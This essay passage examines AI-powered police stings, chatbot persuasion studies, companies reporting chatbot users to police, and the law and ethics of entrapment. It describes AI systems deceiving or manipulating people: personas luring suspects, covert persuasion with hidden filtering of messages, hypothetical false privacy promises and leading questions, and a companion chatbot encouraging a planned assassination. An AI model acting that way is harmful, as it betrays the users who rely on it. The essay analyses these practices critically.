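3. The officer identified him as a maintenance worker at a high school near Chicago, using a phone-number database and Clearview AI, a face-recognition service.
4. They exchanged sexual messages for days, and the man arranged to visit.
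5. Police followed his car with Flock, a network of number-plate cameras, and arrested him when he arrived.

Connecticut officers have used software to make photographs of themselves look younger. *Conn. Police Use AI to Appear Younger in Online Predator Investigations* (2026) describes an officer in Bloomfield who sent such pictures to a 24-year-old man after telling him she was 14. In Hartford, police put three altered pictures of a detective in an advertisement on a website they suspected of selling sex with minors. Three men replied, the detective told them she was 15, and police arrested them at a hotel.

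| Part of the sting | Overwatch, as marketed | Livonia | Hartford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to look | Software scans social media | An officer chose a dating app | Officers chose a website |
| Making the face | AI generated it | AI generated it | AI made a detective look younger |
| Making contact | Personas engage suspects | The man wrote first | The men answered an advertisement |
| Writing the messages | AI | An officer | A detective |
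| Making the arrest | Police | Police | Police |

The messages matter most for entrapment, because Hill and colleagues' definition requires the entrapper to procure the act by communicating with the target. An AI-made face alone is not a request, and it can make a sting fairer. The photographs in Corey Ramelson's case showed a grown woman, whereas a picture that looks like a 14-year-old gives a man who wants an adult a clear reason to leave. An AI-made picture also spares police from using a real child's photograph, a practice that a Hartford lieutenant considered unethical.

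Felipe Rodriguez, a former New York detective, expects defence lawyers to claim entrapment because the picture is not real. That argument is weak on its own. Mike Lawlor, a former prosecutor, says American police may lie about their age online, and that entrapment depends on whether they drew in someone who would not otherwise have offended. In Texas, a man was convicted and sentenced to ten years in prison after an officer used the same technology to pose as a 13-year-old.

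Officers can hold only so many conversations, however. In April 2026, investigators in Douglas County, Colorado, posted ads posing as 14-year-old girls and received hundreds of replies. Axios' *Number of child predator cases stuns investigators* (2026) reports that the sting produced ten criminal cases in two days. Software could have continued all of those conversations for weeks. That might catch more offenders, but it would also let the police keep trying to persuade people who had hesitated.

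### Whether a chatbot can create the intention to commit a crime

Two experiments from 2026 measured how well chatbots persuade people. Neither tested willingness to commit a crime.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked British participants to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with either an AI model or a human persuader, and then rate their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

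The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at about the debaters' speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. "Jason" would need similar limits, since long, instant replies from a shy teenager would soon arouse suspicion. But the coached debaters were about twice as persuasive as ordinary people, so even a chatbot with these limits might out-argue many undercover officers.

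In another of their experiments, AI raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did. This is better evidence about behaviour, because the participants gave away real money. But giving to charity is legal and widely admired, whereas someone who agrees to sell drugs risks prison and has to overcome any moral objection.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to a long undercover relationship. The study recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began covertly arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks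 and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

The covert arguments shifted support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect. The open conversation shifted it by 21 points. The results differed partly because basic income rarely came up in the covert group. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it, 40 percent of that group never saw it mentioned.

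Low exposure does not fully explain why the covert effect was so small. On the researchers' broader measure of opinion, it was 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary). If the whole effect came from the 60 percent who saw a mention, the effect on them was still only about 0.057, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. But most of them had seen only a few passing remarks. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to favour it. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and part of the change remained three weeks later. A slanted conversation can therefore shift opinions reasonably well once people are discussing the relevant subject.

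A police persona could bring up the crime itself instead of waiting for the topic to arise. That would make the exchange more like the open conversation and probably more persuasive. It would also leave a written record of who suggested the crime. A court would find it harder to assess weeks of hints, like those in "Carl Long's" letters to Keith Jacobson, but the experiment gives some reason to think hints would also be less effective. "Heidi" might be more persuasive than the researchers' chatbot if a lonely person became attached to her, though neither experiment tested this.

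An average effect can also be too small to detect and still matter in a sting. Suppose a persona talked to 10,000 people and led one in 500 to commit a crime they would not otherwise have committed. The police would arrest 20 people for crimes the police had caused. An experiment with 3,160 people would be far too small to detect that effect of 0.2 percentage points. The weak result for covert persuasion is therefore much less reassuring about stings than about elections.

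In the clearest criminal case, a chatbot encouraged someone who already had a plan. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes Jaswant Singh Chail, a mentally ill man who told a companion chatbot in 2021 that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. The chatbot called this "very wise" and later assured him that he could do it. Police arrested him in the grounds of Windsor Castle, where he was carrying a crossbow, and the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of why he acted. Nobody had designed the chatbot to catch him, so this was not a sting. The case suggests that a chatbot can strengthen an intention, at least in a vulnerable person, but the idea of killing the Queen came from Chail.

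This evidence makes it plausible that a persona could talk some people into a minor offence, particularly if it proposed the offence openly and they had little objection to it. The evidence does not show how many people a persona could persuade, or how serious an offence they would commit. Researchers could test this more directly by repeating dice games like those that Abeler and colleagues pooled, with a chatbot urging half of the players to misreport their rolls. Such an experiment would still only measure small lies that carry no risk of prison.

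### What a transcript can prove

An AI persona should at least leave a better record than an undercover officer talking to someone in a bar. A complete transcript can show who first mentioned the crime, how clearly the persona stated its age, and how often it asked again after a refusal. Judges need this information under both American tests. In Canada, where the order of a few sentences decided the two telephone cases, a transcript could show whether police had grounds for suspicion before they made an offer.

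A transcript is also better than a summary. The affidavit in the Livonia case quotes the man's sexual replies and says he asked for Caleb's age. The full log would let his lawyer check what the officer wrote in the minutes beforehand and whether the man hesitated in the days afterwards.

But a transcript contains only what the two sides sent each other. With an AI persona, much of the evidence about fairness lies elsewhere:

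- **Instructions.** The text that tells the model how to behave might forbid it to suggest a crime, or might order it to obtain an agreement to buy drugs.
- **Target selection.** The scanning software may have picked the person because of a specific threat, or because of a political post.
- **Discarded messages.** An officer or a second program may have deleted replies before the target saw them.
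- **Failed approaches.** The persona may have tried the same offer on hundreds of other people, or tried ten different offers until one worked.

The basic income experiment shows how much can be missing from a transcript. A participant who reread the conversations would see an assistant that occasionally mentioned a policy, but not its instruction to oppose the participant's own opinion. A second model also checked whether each mention sounded forced, and the researchers' system removed any closing paragraph that did before the participant saw it. A court would need those deleted paragraphs to know what the first model had been trying to do.

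Records of failed approaches matter because prosecutors bring only the successful ones to court. Suppose police test five versions of an offer on 1,000 people each, and the last version, which adds a story about a sick mother, gets 40 people to agree. The transcript of one of those 40 conversations might look like a single sympathetic request. The full results would show that the software had searched for whatever would overcome people's resistance. The full results could also help the prosecution, for example if 990 out of 1,000 people had refused the same offer that the defendant accepted.

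A police force that uses a chatbot has to give it instructions, and can keep a record of them. That record would show how the police told the chatbot to approach suspects. The courts struggled with that question in Sherman's case, where the agent in charge had never asked how his informer approached people. But models do not always follow instructions, so a judge would also need the messages to check whether the persona obeyed a rule against suggesting crimes.

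Software can also be tested in a way that is impossible with a human officer. If the police preserve the exact model, its settings and its instructions, an expert can rerun the conversation from a chosen point many times and see what the model writes next. If the model suggested the crime first in 70 out of 100 replays, that would be good evidence that the suggestion came from the design, even if the defendant raised it first in the real conversation. The replays would be less informative about later messages, because nobody can know how the defendant would have answered different messages.

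Logs can be incomplete or altered too. Criminal Legal News asks whether Overwatch's logs carry digital signatures, which would reveal later tampering, and whether detectives can leave messages out. Signing each message would not reveal that someone had deleted one. Numbering the messages and filing a signed copy of the log each day with a court or another outside body would make deletions much easier to spot.

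The secrecy around Overwatch suggests that defendants might have trouble getting this material. When a member of Pinal County's governing board asked how the program worked, the chief deputy declined to give details, calling them "essentially trade secrets". In *Massive Blue (Pinal County)*, Koebler asked the county for its usage policies, technical explanations and any case reports involving the software. The county released emails in 2024, and Koebler appealed because attachments and the company's presentations were missing. The county asked which records he meant and closed the request when it got no reply. A journalist's request is different from a defendant's right to see evidence, but a police force that does not hold the instructions and logs may be unable to give them to anyone.

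### What the EU's AI Act allows

The EU's AI Act would apply if a European police force used a product like Overwatch. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban is narrower than it sounds, because three things must also be true:

1. The technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision.
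2. The person takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
3. The decision causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban has no exception for the police, although the Act does not cover systems used exclusively for national security. A persona that answers a message, gives its age and waits would probably be lawful. A persona that exploited a lonely man's affection until he agreed to sell drugs might not be, particularly if he had never considered selling them before. A court would have to decide whether a prison sentence for a crime the person did commit counts as significant harm. The second condition also resembles the European Court of Human Rights' definition of incitement, so a sting that broke the ban would often risk being unfair under human rights law too.

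Article 5 also prohibits AI systems that predict, solely from a profile or an assessment of someone's personality, whether that person will commit a crime. AI may still support a human assessment that is already based on objective facts linked to a crime. A police force therefore could not send "Jason" to everyone a personality model rated as a likely trafficker.

The Act is more lenient about hiding that the persona is a machine. Article 50, which took effect for chatbots in August 2026, requires providers to design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This duty does not apply to systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes, provided there are appropriate safeguards for other people's rights. A similar exception covers deepfakes, so police with legal authority could use an AI-made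 face without labelling it. The ban on manipulation still applies in both cases.

A private employer could hardly rely on the police exception. If the expense monitor posed as "Anna from accounts" and invited employees to pad their claims, it would break the disclosure rule even if nobody accepted. But the rule only requires that people know they are talking to an AI. The monitor could comply by introducing itself as a chatbot and still falsely promise that the conversation was confidential.

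## Chatbots that report their users

Unlike Overwatch's personas, which seek out suspects, ordinary chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude wait for people to write to them. Both companies still scan conversations for threats and sometimes tell the police. OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). This is passive monitoring, because the scanning does not change the choices users face. Fairly small changes to what the chatbot says could turn this monitoring into a sting.

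### How a conversation reaches the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process:

1. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. They include classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as "threat" or "harmless".
2. When these systems flag a conversation, trained staff read it in context and look for patterns over time. They can dismiss the flag, close the account or pass the case on.
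3. The company investigates the more serious cases in depth, using structured criteria and taking advice from mental-health experts on the difficult ones.
4. OpenAI notifies the police if a conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

A user can meet this standard without stating a target, a weapon and a date. That is sensible, since few people would include all three when describing a plan, but it leaves a lot to the staff's judgement.

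OpenAI has also faced criticism for reporting too little. It banned the ChatGPT account of the person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but decided the case did not meet its threshold for telling the police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town, according to oracore.dev's *Why OpenAI Must Stop Treating Violent Threats as a Threshold Test*, which cites CBS News and argues for a lower threshold. A company gets far more public blame for failing to report a killer than for causing a needless police visit, so it has a strong incentive to report more.

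Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how often its referrals are mistaken. Rijo points out that the company did not say how many of the 200 referrals led to arrests, which countries received them, or how many conversations it had scanned. OpenAI has promised a safety report in early 2027 but has not promised to include these figures.

Police can also ask OpenAI for data. OpenAI (2025) requires a warrant or its equivalent before giving American police the content of a conversation, except in an emergency, and normally tells the user first. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. The company volunteered more cases in three months than governments requested in these two categories in the previous six months. The rule about telling users covers government demands and does not mention referrals that OpenAI starts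 itself.

### Darren Zhou's messages to ChatGPT

Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida, began writing to ChatGPT about his ex-girlfriend after they separated in March 2026. Over about two months, his messages turned into a plan to kill her and then himself. *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026), which draws on court records, reports that he named weapons he said he had bought and described tracking her movements. His lawyer later said that Zhou owned no guns (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*).

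OpenAI sent the messages to the FBI, which passed them to the Palm Beach County sheriff. Officers visited the woman to check that she was safe. She had kept screenshots of harassing messages from a series of unfamiliar numbers, and detectives matched details in them to the ChatGPT record. They arrested Zhou on 29 May, about six days after hearing from the FBI, according to 爱范儿's *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese account based partly on the Palm Beach Post.

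On 13 August Zhou pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, making written threats to kill or injure, and unlawful use of a communication device. The judge gave him eight years' probation, including two years with a GPS ankle monitor, and withheld adjudication, so he has no formal conviction.

The case is a good argument for passive monitoring. Zhou was already harassing the woman, and the police had evidence of this from outside ChatGPT. Nobody can know whether he would have attacked her, but she was in a much better position once the police knew about the plan.

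However, a police officer who read the file said it held Zhou's messages but not ChatGPT's replies, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which summarises a USA Today report. He thought the messages read like rehearsal and planning, not vague venting. Without the replies, he could not tell whether ChatGPT had urged Zhou to get help, asked him for details or agreed with him.

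### A threat typed into Claude

The second case depends more on the chat itself. In September 2026, a 30-year-old woman from Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude that she was going to "shoot up" the sheriff's office. The next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's automated system flagged the messages, and human reviewers judged them serious enough to report. Deputies arrested her at home (Dellinger, 2026, *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*). Anthropic states on its support pages that it may disclose user data without a legal order if doing so could prevent imminent death or physical harm.

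The woman told deputies that she used Claude like a "diary". Prosecutors charged her with making written threats, which carries up to 15 years in prison. Because the alleged crime is the message itself, a chatbot that coaxes someone into typing a threat may be helping to produce the offence, unlike an expense monitor that gets an employee to admit to padding past claims.

Her belief about privacy could also affect whether she is guilty. Florida's law covers threats sent in a way that lets another person see them. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that a speaker at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would find the words threatening. Someone who thought she was writing in a diary could argue that she expected no one else to read it. Her argument would be stronger if the chatbot had told her that no one else would.

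### Three changes that would make it a sting

The first change would be a false statement that the chat is private. Suppose Zhou had asked whether anyone else would read his messages and ChatGPT had answered, "No, this stays between us." People who believed this would write more freely, as ANOM's users did. The promise would remove a reason to keep a threat to oneself, though, as with ANOM, it would not be entrapment on its own.

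The company could also have the chatbot ask questions designed to draw out a plan, such as "Which gun would you use?" or "When does she leave the gym?" Some angry users would respond by making up plans they didn't have before the chatbot asked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people complain to a chatbot about a former partner and 100 of them have a real plan to hurt that person. If all 100 describe their plan when asked, and only one in a thousand of the others makes one up, the company will collect about 1,100 plans, of which about 9 percent are real.

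Counsellors ask similar questions because someone trying to prevent a killing needs to know whether there is a gun in the house. One way to tell whether a chatbot is asking to help or to gather evidence is to consider whether it would ask the same question if it could not report the answer. A counsellor would still ask about the gun in order to suggest giving it to a friend. A chatbot that asked for the target, the weapon and the date in turn, without offering help after any of the answers, would be gathering evidence for the police.

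The third change would be for the company to encourage Zhou. If it instructed its chatbot to tell him that his ex-girlfriend deserved to be punished, intending to report whatever he planned next, the company would be trying to entrap him.

A chatbot may also encourage someone even if nobody intends a sting. Developers train chatbots partly on what users like, and users tend to like agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering and agreeable. If a jealous man writes that his ex-girlfriend is humiliating him, a chatbot may reply that his anger is completely understandable, and he may take that as approval of what he wants to do about it. Jaswant Singh Chail's companion chatbot went much further in encouraging him.

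This would not be entrapment, because nobody encourages the user in order to expose him. The arrangement is still uncomfortable, since one part of a company's product could strengthen an intention that another part reports to the police. With no government agent involved, an American defendant could at best argue that his words were less serious, or his sentence too harsh, in light of the chatbot's replies. He would need access to those replies to make either argument.

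Police arrested a Brazilian farmer and held him for 54 days after OpenAI reported his ChatGPT conversations about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. He denies guilt. According to a news report that Rijo summarises, his lawyer says OpenAI gave investigators only what the farmer typed, without ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI may have wanted to disclose as little as possible, which is reasonable while someone may be in danger. But a court that has to decide whether the man was planning, fantasising or responding to a question needs to see ChatGPT's answers too.

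OpenAI has also changed ChatGPT so that it will be able to end a chat when someone seems to be fixating on violence, according to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*. This works against a sting, because an undercover officer would want the person to keep talking.

### What users are told and what they believe

OpenAI tells users that it monitors them. Its *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May 2026, says that automated systems look for content that breaks its rules and that staff may review what they find. It lists what the company may do about a violation, including issuing warnings and closing accounts. The list does not mention referrals to the police, so a user has to read the separate April statement to learn about them.

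The company's first announcement was also easy to miss. Al-Sibai reported for Futurism that OpenAI disclosed the practice in the middle of a long blog post about mental health, and that many users were furious when they found out. Their anger suggests they had expected more privacy.

*Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns Toward the Use of General-Purpose LLM Chatbots for Mental Health* (Kwesi et al., 2025) reports interviews with 21 Americans who had used chatbots for emotional support. Some wrongly believed that the laws protecting what patients tell a therapist also covered their chats. Twenty-one interviews are too few to show how common this mistake is, but a large survey could measure it by asking users who they think can read their chats and when they think a company might call the police.

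People may also know the rule and forget it. Cotton (2026), in *Why the New Surveillance Doesn't Feel Like Surveillance at All*, compares chatbots to a maid whose employers hide little from her because they do not think her opinion matters. Cotton adds that people have long told computers more than they tell other people about drugs, crime and suicidal thoughts, and that a chatbot's conversational manner makes it easier to forget the company behind it.

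A company that lets users forget their chats may not be private benefits from their mistake much as it would if it had falsely promised them privacy. It could easily correct the mistake by having the chatbot say, when a conversation turns to hurting someone, that staff may read it and may contact the police. Some dangerous people would then stop writing, and the police would lose those leads. Others might reconsider their plans, which would be better than an arrest.

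### False privacy promises in consumer law

American law gives companies a good reason not to lie about whether their chatbots report users. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. In 2023 the FTC required BetterHelp, an online counselling service, to pay $7.8 million after accusing it of promising to keep people's health information private and then sharing it with Facebook and other companies for advertising.

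The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. Chatbots sometimes make things up, and if one wrongly tells a user that nobody at the company can read the conversation, the FTC could act against the company even though no employee wrote that sentence. A correct statement deep in the privacy policy might not protect the company. In a 2024 Canadian case, a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its website chatbot's wrong advice about refunds, although the right information was elsewhere on the site.

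The law has large gaps, though. Consumers cannot sue under the federal act, although many state laws let them sue. The act does not stop police from lying to suspects. An employee who believes the expense monitor's promise is also not a typical consumer. A breach by a private company would not normally keep the user's messages out of a criminal trial, because American courts exclude evidence mainly to deter government misconduct.

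### When a company searches for the police

The Fourth Amendment likewise restricts the government, not private companies. OpenAI can therefore scan its own service without a warrant and give the results to the police. But a court may treat a company as a government agent if the government encouraged the search or took part in it. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (De Mello Barreto, 2025) explains how courts have applied this rule to child-abuse images. Federal law requires online companies to report any they find but does not require them to look. In *United States v. Rosenow*, a federal appeals court upheld this arrangement because "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching".

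By the same reasoning, a law requiring chatbot companies to report the threats they discover would probably not change the companies' private status, but a law requiring them to scan every conversation might. De Mello Barreto notes that if the law requires only reports, some companies may stop looking for threats so that they have nothing to report.

The harder cases would arise after a company refers a user to the police. Suppose a detective asks OpenAI to leave a reported user's account open for another week. OpenAI would normally close the account of someone planning violence, so keeping it open would serve the police's purposes more than its own. If the detective also asked OpenAI to have ChatGPT find out where the user kept his gun, a court would have strong grounds for treating ChatGPT as a government informer. The user could then claim entrapment if ChatGPT had pushed him into a crime.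 He would have less chance of proving an illegal search, because of the doctrine of misplaced trust.

The police may also need a warrant to read what a company sends them. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched a man's email attachments to known child-abuse images, but no Google employee had opened the files. A federal appeals court held that an officer needed a warrant to open them, because the officer would learn more than Google had. Human review before a referral protects prosecutors as well as users. If OpenAI's staff had read 20 messages and sent the police 2,000, a defence lawyer could object to the 1,980 that the staff had not read.

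Federal privacy law also limits what companies can report. De Mello Barreto explains that it lets them voluntarily give users' communications to the police when they reasonably believe someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. That exception covers a plan like Zhou's but not a confession to padding expenses. A company that wanted to report minor crimes would need another legal ground, such as the user's consent.

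### Whether the developers' rules would allow the lie

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says the model should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with. A business that uses Claude can give it a different name or tell it to keep information to itself, but cannot turn it against the basic interests of the people it talks to. If the company's expense monitor ran on Claude, it should therefore refuse to tell an employee that "finance never sees this chat" when finance does. It could decline to say who reads the chat, though a careful employee would probably then suspect that finance does.

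OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in October 2026, makes honesty and transparency one of five values, and a false promise of privacy clearly conflicts with that value. But the Spec's foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and an employer might argue that its instructions express the intent the model should follow. That argument should fail because the employee is also relying on the model, though the Spec leaves the model to reach that conclusion using its own judgement.

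Neither set of rules prevents a company from monitoring users. The scanning software is separate from the chatbot, so ChatGPT's answers can be truthful while another program scans the conversation. An employer could also put the lie outside the chat, for example in a banner above the window that reads "Your conversations are confidential". The model would not have written the banner, which might not be included in its input. Anthropic's constitution covers only the company's general-access models, so it would not settle how a model built for undercover police work should behave.

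## Why tempting people in order to catch them may be wrong

An AI that monitors expenses could run a sting without breaking a rule against lying. It could introduce itself as company software, say truthfully that many people round up their mileage, suggest that an employee do the same, and report the employee if they agree. Entrapment law would rarely help an employee who was only dismissed, so the objection has to be moral.

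Haeg explains why such an objection is hard to find. Most people think it is wrong to punish the student who delivered drugs from a party in response to an undercover officer's repeated requests. But if a real dealer had talked the student into the same delivery, courts would punish the student, who would have made the same choice for the same reasons. Philosophers disagree about why the officer's involvement should matter.

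### The case for stings

Some crimes have victims but nobody who will report them. Police have traditionally relied on victims to complain and to supply much of the evidence, as the philosopher Gerald Dworkin (1988) notes in *The serpent beguiled me and I did eat*. The children in York Region could hardly report the men who paid for sex with them, and both parties to a bribe want to keep it quiet. Ashworth (1999), in *What is Wrong with Entrapment?*, names terrorism, drug trafficking and major robberies as particularly difficult to police.

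The targets also chose freely. Landon Williams could have hung up when a stranger asked him for crack cocaine, and Ivan Cavca could have left the chainsaw in the evidence store. A tempting offer usually does not excuse what someone does, although a threat can.

Temptation by a private person does not excuse a crime. Yaffe (2005), in *The Government Beguiled Me*, recalls that the first American court to consider an entrapment defence, in 1864, rejected it because God had not excused Eve for listening to the serpent. He imagines two people who have never stolen anything. A different stranger offers each of them security codes, and both commit the burglary. One of the strangers secretly works for the government. Yaffe argues that this affects how responsible each burglar is, but a defender of stings can fairly ask how a fact unknown to both burglars could make one of them less guilty.

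Officials have a further reason to accept tests, because they chose jobs that give them power over others. Hill and colleagues think a police force could require officers, as a condition of employment, to give up any right not to be entrapped. This is a good argument for testing recruits who know about the tests when they join, but a weaker one for testing people who are already in a job when the government extends testing to it, as Hungary did with healthcare workers.

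These points support some stings but not all of them. Lippke (2017), in *A Limited Defense of What Some Will Regard as Entrapment*, would let police offer someone a crime under strict conditions:

- The police can show a court that the person actively intends to commit such a crime.
- The offer resembles opportunities the person already has.
- The police do not apply pressure, and stop if the person seems to have given up the intention.
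- The crime would cause serious harm, and the police have no better way to prevent it.

If the police exceed these limits, Lippke would have the court dismiss the resulting charges.

### Dworkin: the state should not create the crimes it punishes

Dworkin thought it incoherent for an official to invite people to do what the law forbids. Hill, McLeod and Tanyi (2022), in *What Is the Incoherence Objection to Legal Entrapment?*, reconstruct his argument roughly as follows:

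1. Police who entrap someone they have no good reason to suspect create a crime.
2. Police who entrap someone they reasonably suspect of that kind of crime detect one.
3. Nobody can both create and detect the same crime.
4. The police exist to detect crime, and creating it is contrary to that purpose.

The police should therefore not entrap people they do not suspect. The argument seems to fit Keith Jacobson's case well, since the government had no good evidence against him before it sold him the magazine.

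Hill and colleagues reply that the third premise is false, because the inspectors both created and detected Jacobson's crime. The argument works better if it contrasts creating a crime with preventing it, since nobody can do both. Even then, the police do not have to prevent every crime they can. They may let a minor dealer carry on for a week to find his boss. To rule out all entrapment, Dworkin would need the police to have an absolute duty never to create a crime, even a small one that would prevent a massacre, and few people would accept a duty that strict.

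His exception for suspects is also doubtful. Sherman, for example, had drug convictions but was trying to give up drugs. Hill and colleagues point out that a criminal record shows a tendency towards a type of crime, and that someone with that tendency may still not be inclined to commit the particular crime they are offered.

The argument applies poorly to employers, who do not exist to prevent crime. Haeg imagines a boss who wants to fire an employee without paying him severance. The boss sends a colleague to talk the employee into breaking a company rule, watches on CCTV, and fires him immediately. This looks wrong for much the same reason as police entrapment, although the state is not involved. And if a company's monitor entrapped an employee and the company then went to the police, the state could truthfully say that it had not created the crime.

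### Howard: entrapment subverts the target's conscience

The political philosopher Jeffrey Howard puts the target at the centre. Stanhope (2019), in *Against Jeffrey Howard on Entrapment*, sets out Howard's argument before attacking it:

1. People can reason about right and wrong and act on their conclusions.
2. Everyone owes this capacity respect.
3. The capacity is valuable largely because it leads people to act rightly, so respecting it means supporting its successful use.
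4. Knowingly making someone more likely to do wrong is incompatible with that support.

Anyone who entraps a person therefore wrongs that person, even if no prosecution follows. A private tempter commits the same wrong. According to Lippke, Howard would prohibit entrapment and punish the people who do it. Howard does not conclude, however, that the target should go free.

Howard's argument explains what was wrong with begging Sherman for drugs. It also applies to the letters to Jacobson, because Howard objects to giving people false beliefs about morality as well as to tempting them. For two years, lobbying groups invented by the government told Jacobson that the law itself was wrong.

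Stanhope rejects the third premise. Liberals value people's freedom to choose a career even when they choose badly, because choosing for oneself is part of being an agent. He thinks the same is true of moral choices, so a man who considers a bribe and takes it has used his capacity to reason about right and wrong as much as a man who refuses. In his view, respect requires only that people have the basic conditions for moral reasoning, such as enough sleep, a decent education, and freedom from indoctrination and excessive pain. Stanhope suspects that entrapment is sometimes permissible and even obligatory.

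His reply is convincing for a single clear offer, which doesn't interfere with the target's reasoning. It is less convincing for Jacobson, because two years of disguised propaganda come fairly close to indoctrination. It would also be less convincing for an employee whose monitor had waited until the end of a night shift to suggest a false claim.

### Haeg: hiding the aim to punish

Haeg's explanation would cover the truthful monitor. He imagines that John gives his colleague Linda good reasons to accept a job offer. John knows she may soon get a better offer, for a job he wants himself. Even if Linda also knows the better offer may come, John manipulates her by hiding what he wants. In the same way, an entrapper encourages someone to act while hiding an aim that is bad for them. Punishing the target then completes the manipulation and makes it worse.

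This answers the puzzle about the real dealer, who wanted the student to deliver the drugs and get away with it. It also means that the state has a reason not to punish someone whose jealous rival talked him into a minor crime to get him jailed. Haeg accepts this conclusion, but thinks that if the crime had a victim, what the state owes the victim could outweigh what it owes the offender.

He makes an exception for people who will probably commit a similar crime at some other time, when the police could not easily catch them. By planning the crime, they have made themselves liable to deception. Such a person may have little complaint about a planted wallet, but Cavca would have a strong one, because the authorities had no evidence about him when they sent the tester.

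### Squires: unequal exposure to temptation

The *Looseley* decision lets English police offer an "unexceptional opportunity" to commit a crime. The English lawyer Dan Squires pointed out that this is odd, because criminal law normally ignores how much temptation surrounds a person. A man who grew up among drug dealers, for example, cannot use that as a defence. But his surroundings matter in entrapment cases, because courts consider whether the police introduced a temptation that people there would not ordinarily meet.

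The resulting argument about fairness has three steps:

1. Whether people commit crimes depends partly on the temptations they happen to meet.
2. Courts do not excuse those who meet many temptations in everyday life.
3. Entrapment law excuses some people who meet a temptation only because the police supplied it.

Squires suggested that entrapment law protects people whose backgrounds do not usually make serious crime a plausible option. Suppose an officer offers heroin for resale to a man in the six-block area that Vancouver police targeted and to an accountant in a quiet suburb, and both accept. The accountant has the better defence because such offers are far less common where he lives, although he probably had better alternatives to crime. Lippke's requirement that offers resemble existing opportunities also favours the accountant.

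Anyone who excuses the accountant because he would have stayed honest in his usual surroundings needs to explain why the other man's surroundings don't count, though the comparison doesn't show that punishing either man is unfair. One possible answer is that the police are much more responsible for temptations they create than for those they find. But the state also influences how many temptations a poor neighbourhood contains, and Howard argues that governments wrong their citizens when bad schools and scarce jobs push them towards crime.

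Haeg mentions a related argument by Anthony Dillof that it is unfair to single out one person for punishment to deter everyone else when many others would also have given in. Richard Arroyo could have made this argument about the $20 bill. But police catch only some speeding drivers, and most people don't think that makes the fines unfair.

### Why asking is worse than tempting

Hill and colleagues argue that, other things being equal, entrapment is worse than intentional temptation, which is worse than virtue testing. An obvious explanation would be that entrapment involves the most temptation. They reject this for three reasons:

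- Entrapment need not involve temptation at all. A regular dealer like Williams may feel no inner conflict when a customer calls.
- People can resist most temptations, so a tempted person usually remains at least partly responsible.
- Intending that someone do wrong is not always wrong. In 1842 John Francis tried to shoot Queen Victoria. Suppose that Prince Albert had seen him loading his pistol, and had waited for him to point it before raising the alarm, so as to catch him red-handed. Albert would have intended Francis to point the gun, but Hill and colleagues think he would have done nothing wrong.

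Their own explanation is that an entrapper takes the side of the wrongful act:

1. An entrapper procures a wrongful act by asking for it or recommending it.
2. Asking for an act allies the entrapper with it more closely than merely tempting someone does.
3. The more closely someone allies themselves with a wrongful act, the worse their own action is, other things being equal.

They compare this to the common view that lying is worse than misleading someone, because a liar vouches for the falsehood. They also consider how the target could protest afterwards. "But you told me to do it!" is a reasonable protest, and a stronger one than "But you tempted me!" An employee could make the stronger protest to the monitor that urged padding, but not to the company that left a duplicate refund in an account.

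On this view, an entrapper acts badly even if the target refuses. Hill and colleagues describe a junior police officer who dislikes entrapment but has orders to ask suspects for drugs. The officer asks only people who will probably say no. Hill and colleagues think even this is harder to justify than temptation, because the officer is still asking for something that nobody should ask for.

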